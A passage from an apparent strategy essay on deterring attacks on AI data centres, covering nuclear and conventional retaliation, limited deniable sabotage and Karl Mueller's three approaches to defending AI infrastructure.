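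This reasoning would favour the least dangerous response that could stop further attacks. If the owner could destroy the rival's missile launchers or disrupt its cyber units by conventional means, a nuclear strike would add danger for little extra protection. Any retaliation might also provoke more attacks.

The owner might instead attack the rival's data centres, which could lower q as well as punish the attack. But the threat of this may be a weak deterrent. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that a country losing the AI race might gladly lose some of its own hardware to destroy more valuable hardware on the other side. To deter such a country, the owner would probably have to threaten something beyond its AI industry, and such a threat can be harder to believe because carrying it out would escalate the conflict.

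### Limited and deniable attacks

A rival could avoid most of these problems by keeping its attacks small. Disabling cooling equipment, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline, as Brookings notes, without destroying any chips. Mueller thinks nuclear and conventional forces may do much to discourage large attacks on American or Chinese AI infrastructure, but he is certain that some subtler, more limited attacks would carry little or no chance of a nuclear response. Neither side would know in advance exactly which attacks would provoke one.

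This uncertainty leaves room for salami tactics. For the convinced leader with ten equal sites, each site would justify a risk of about 2.4%. If the rival caused unexplained fires at three of them over six months, the leader might never find a good moment to respond. A leader who was only 50% sure that China was responsible would also have to consider a 50% chance that retaliation would hit a nuclear-armed country that had done nothing. Mueller offers the partial reassurance that an attack small enough to hide may also do less damage.

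Mueller groups the defences into three approaches. The first, protect and preempt, includes hiding and hardening sites, shooting down incoming weapons, and building spare capacity. It can also include attacking the rival's weapons first, which risks escalation. These defences work even against an attacker nobody can identify, but the owner has to pay for most of them in advance. An attacker can look for whatever the owner has left unprotected. Private companies may also resist paying for resilience they see no need for.

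The second approach, threaten and respond, uses a country's existing military forces. It depends on the country knowing who attacked and persuading its rival that it would respond. Mueller notes that some threats of retaliation are credible without special effort, because retaliating after an attack would plainly be in the victim's interest.

The third, reassure and reward, aims to make peace more attractive than attack. A government might share some technology, let its rival see more of its AI work, or even deliberately leave its own data centres vulnerable. Mueller thinks reassurance between the United States and China will be difficult at present. But he warns against assuming that China wants to attack, since it might prefer to let American companies do the expensive research and then copy and apply the results.

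The approaches can conflict. A government cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them vulnerable in order to reassure a rival, and transparency may help the rival choose its targets. Mueller sees fewer such conflicts in building spare capacity and improving ways to identify attackers, because neither threatens anyone else much.

Spare capacity would also reduce d. Each site would then justify less nuclear risk, so threats to defend it might become less believable. The owner would still be better off, because a rival would gain less by destroying the site.
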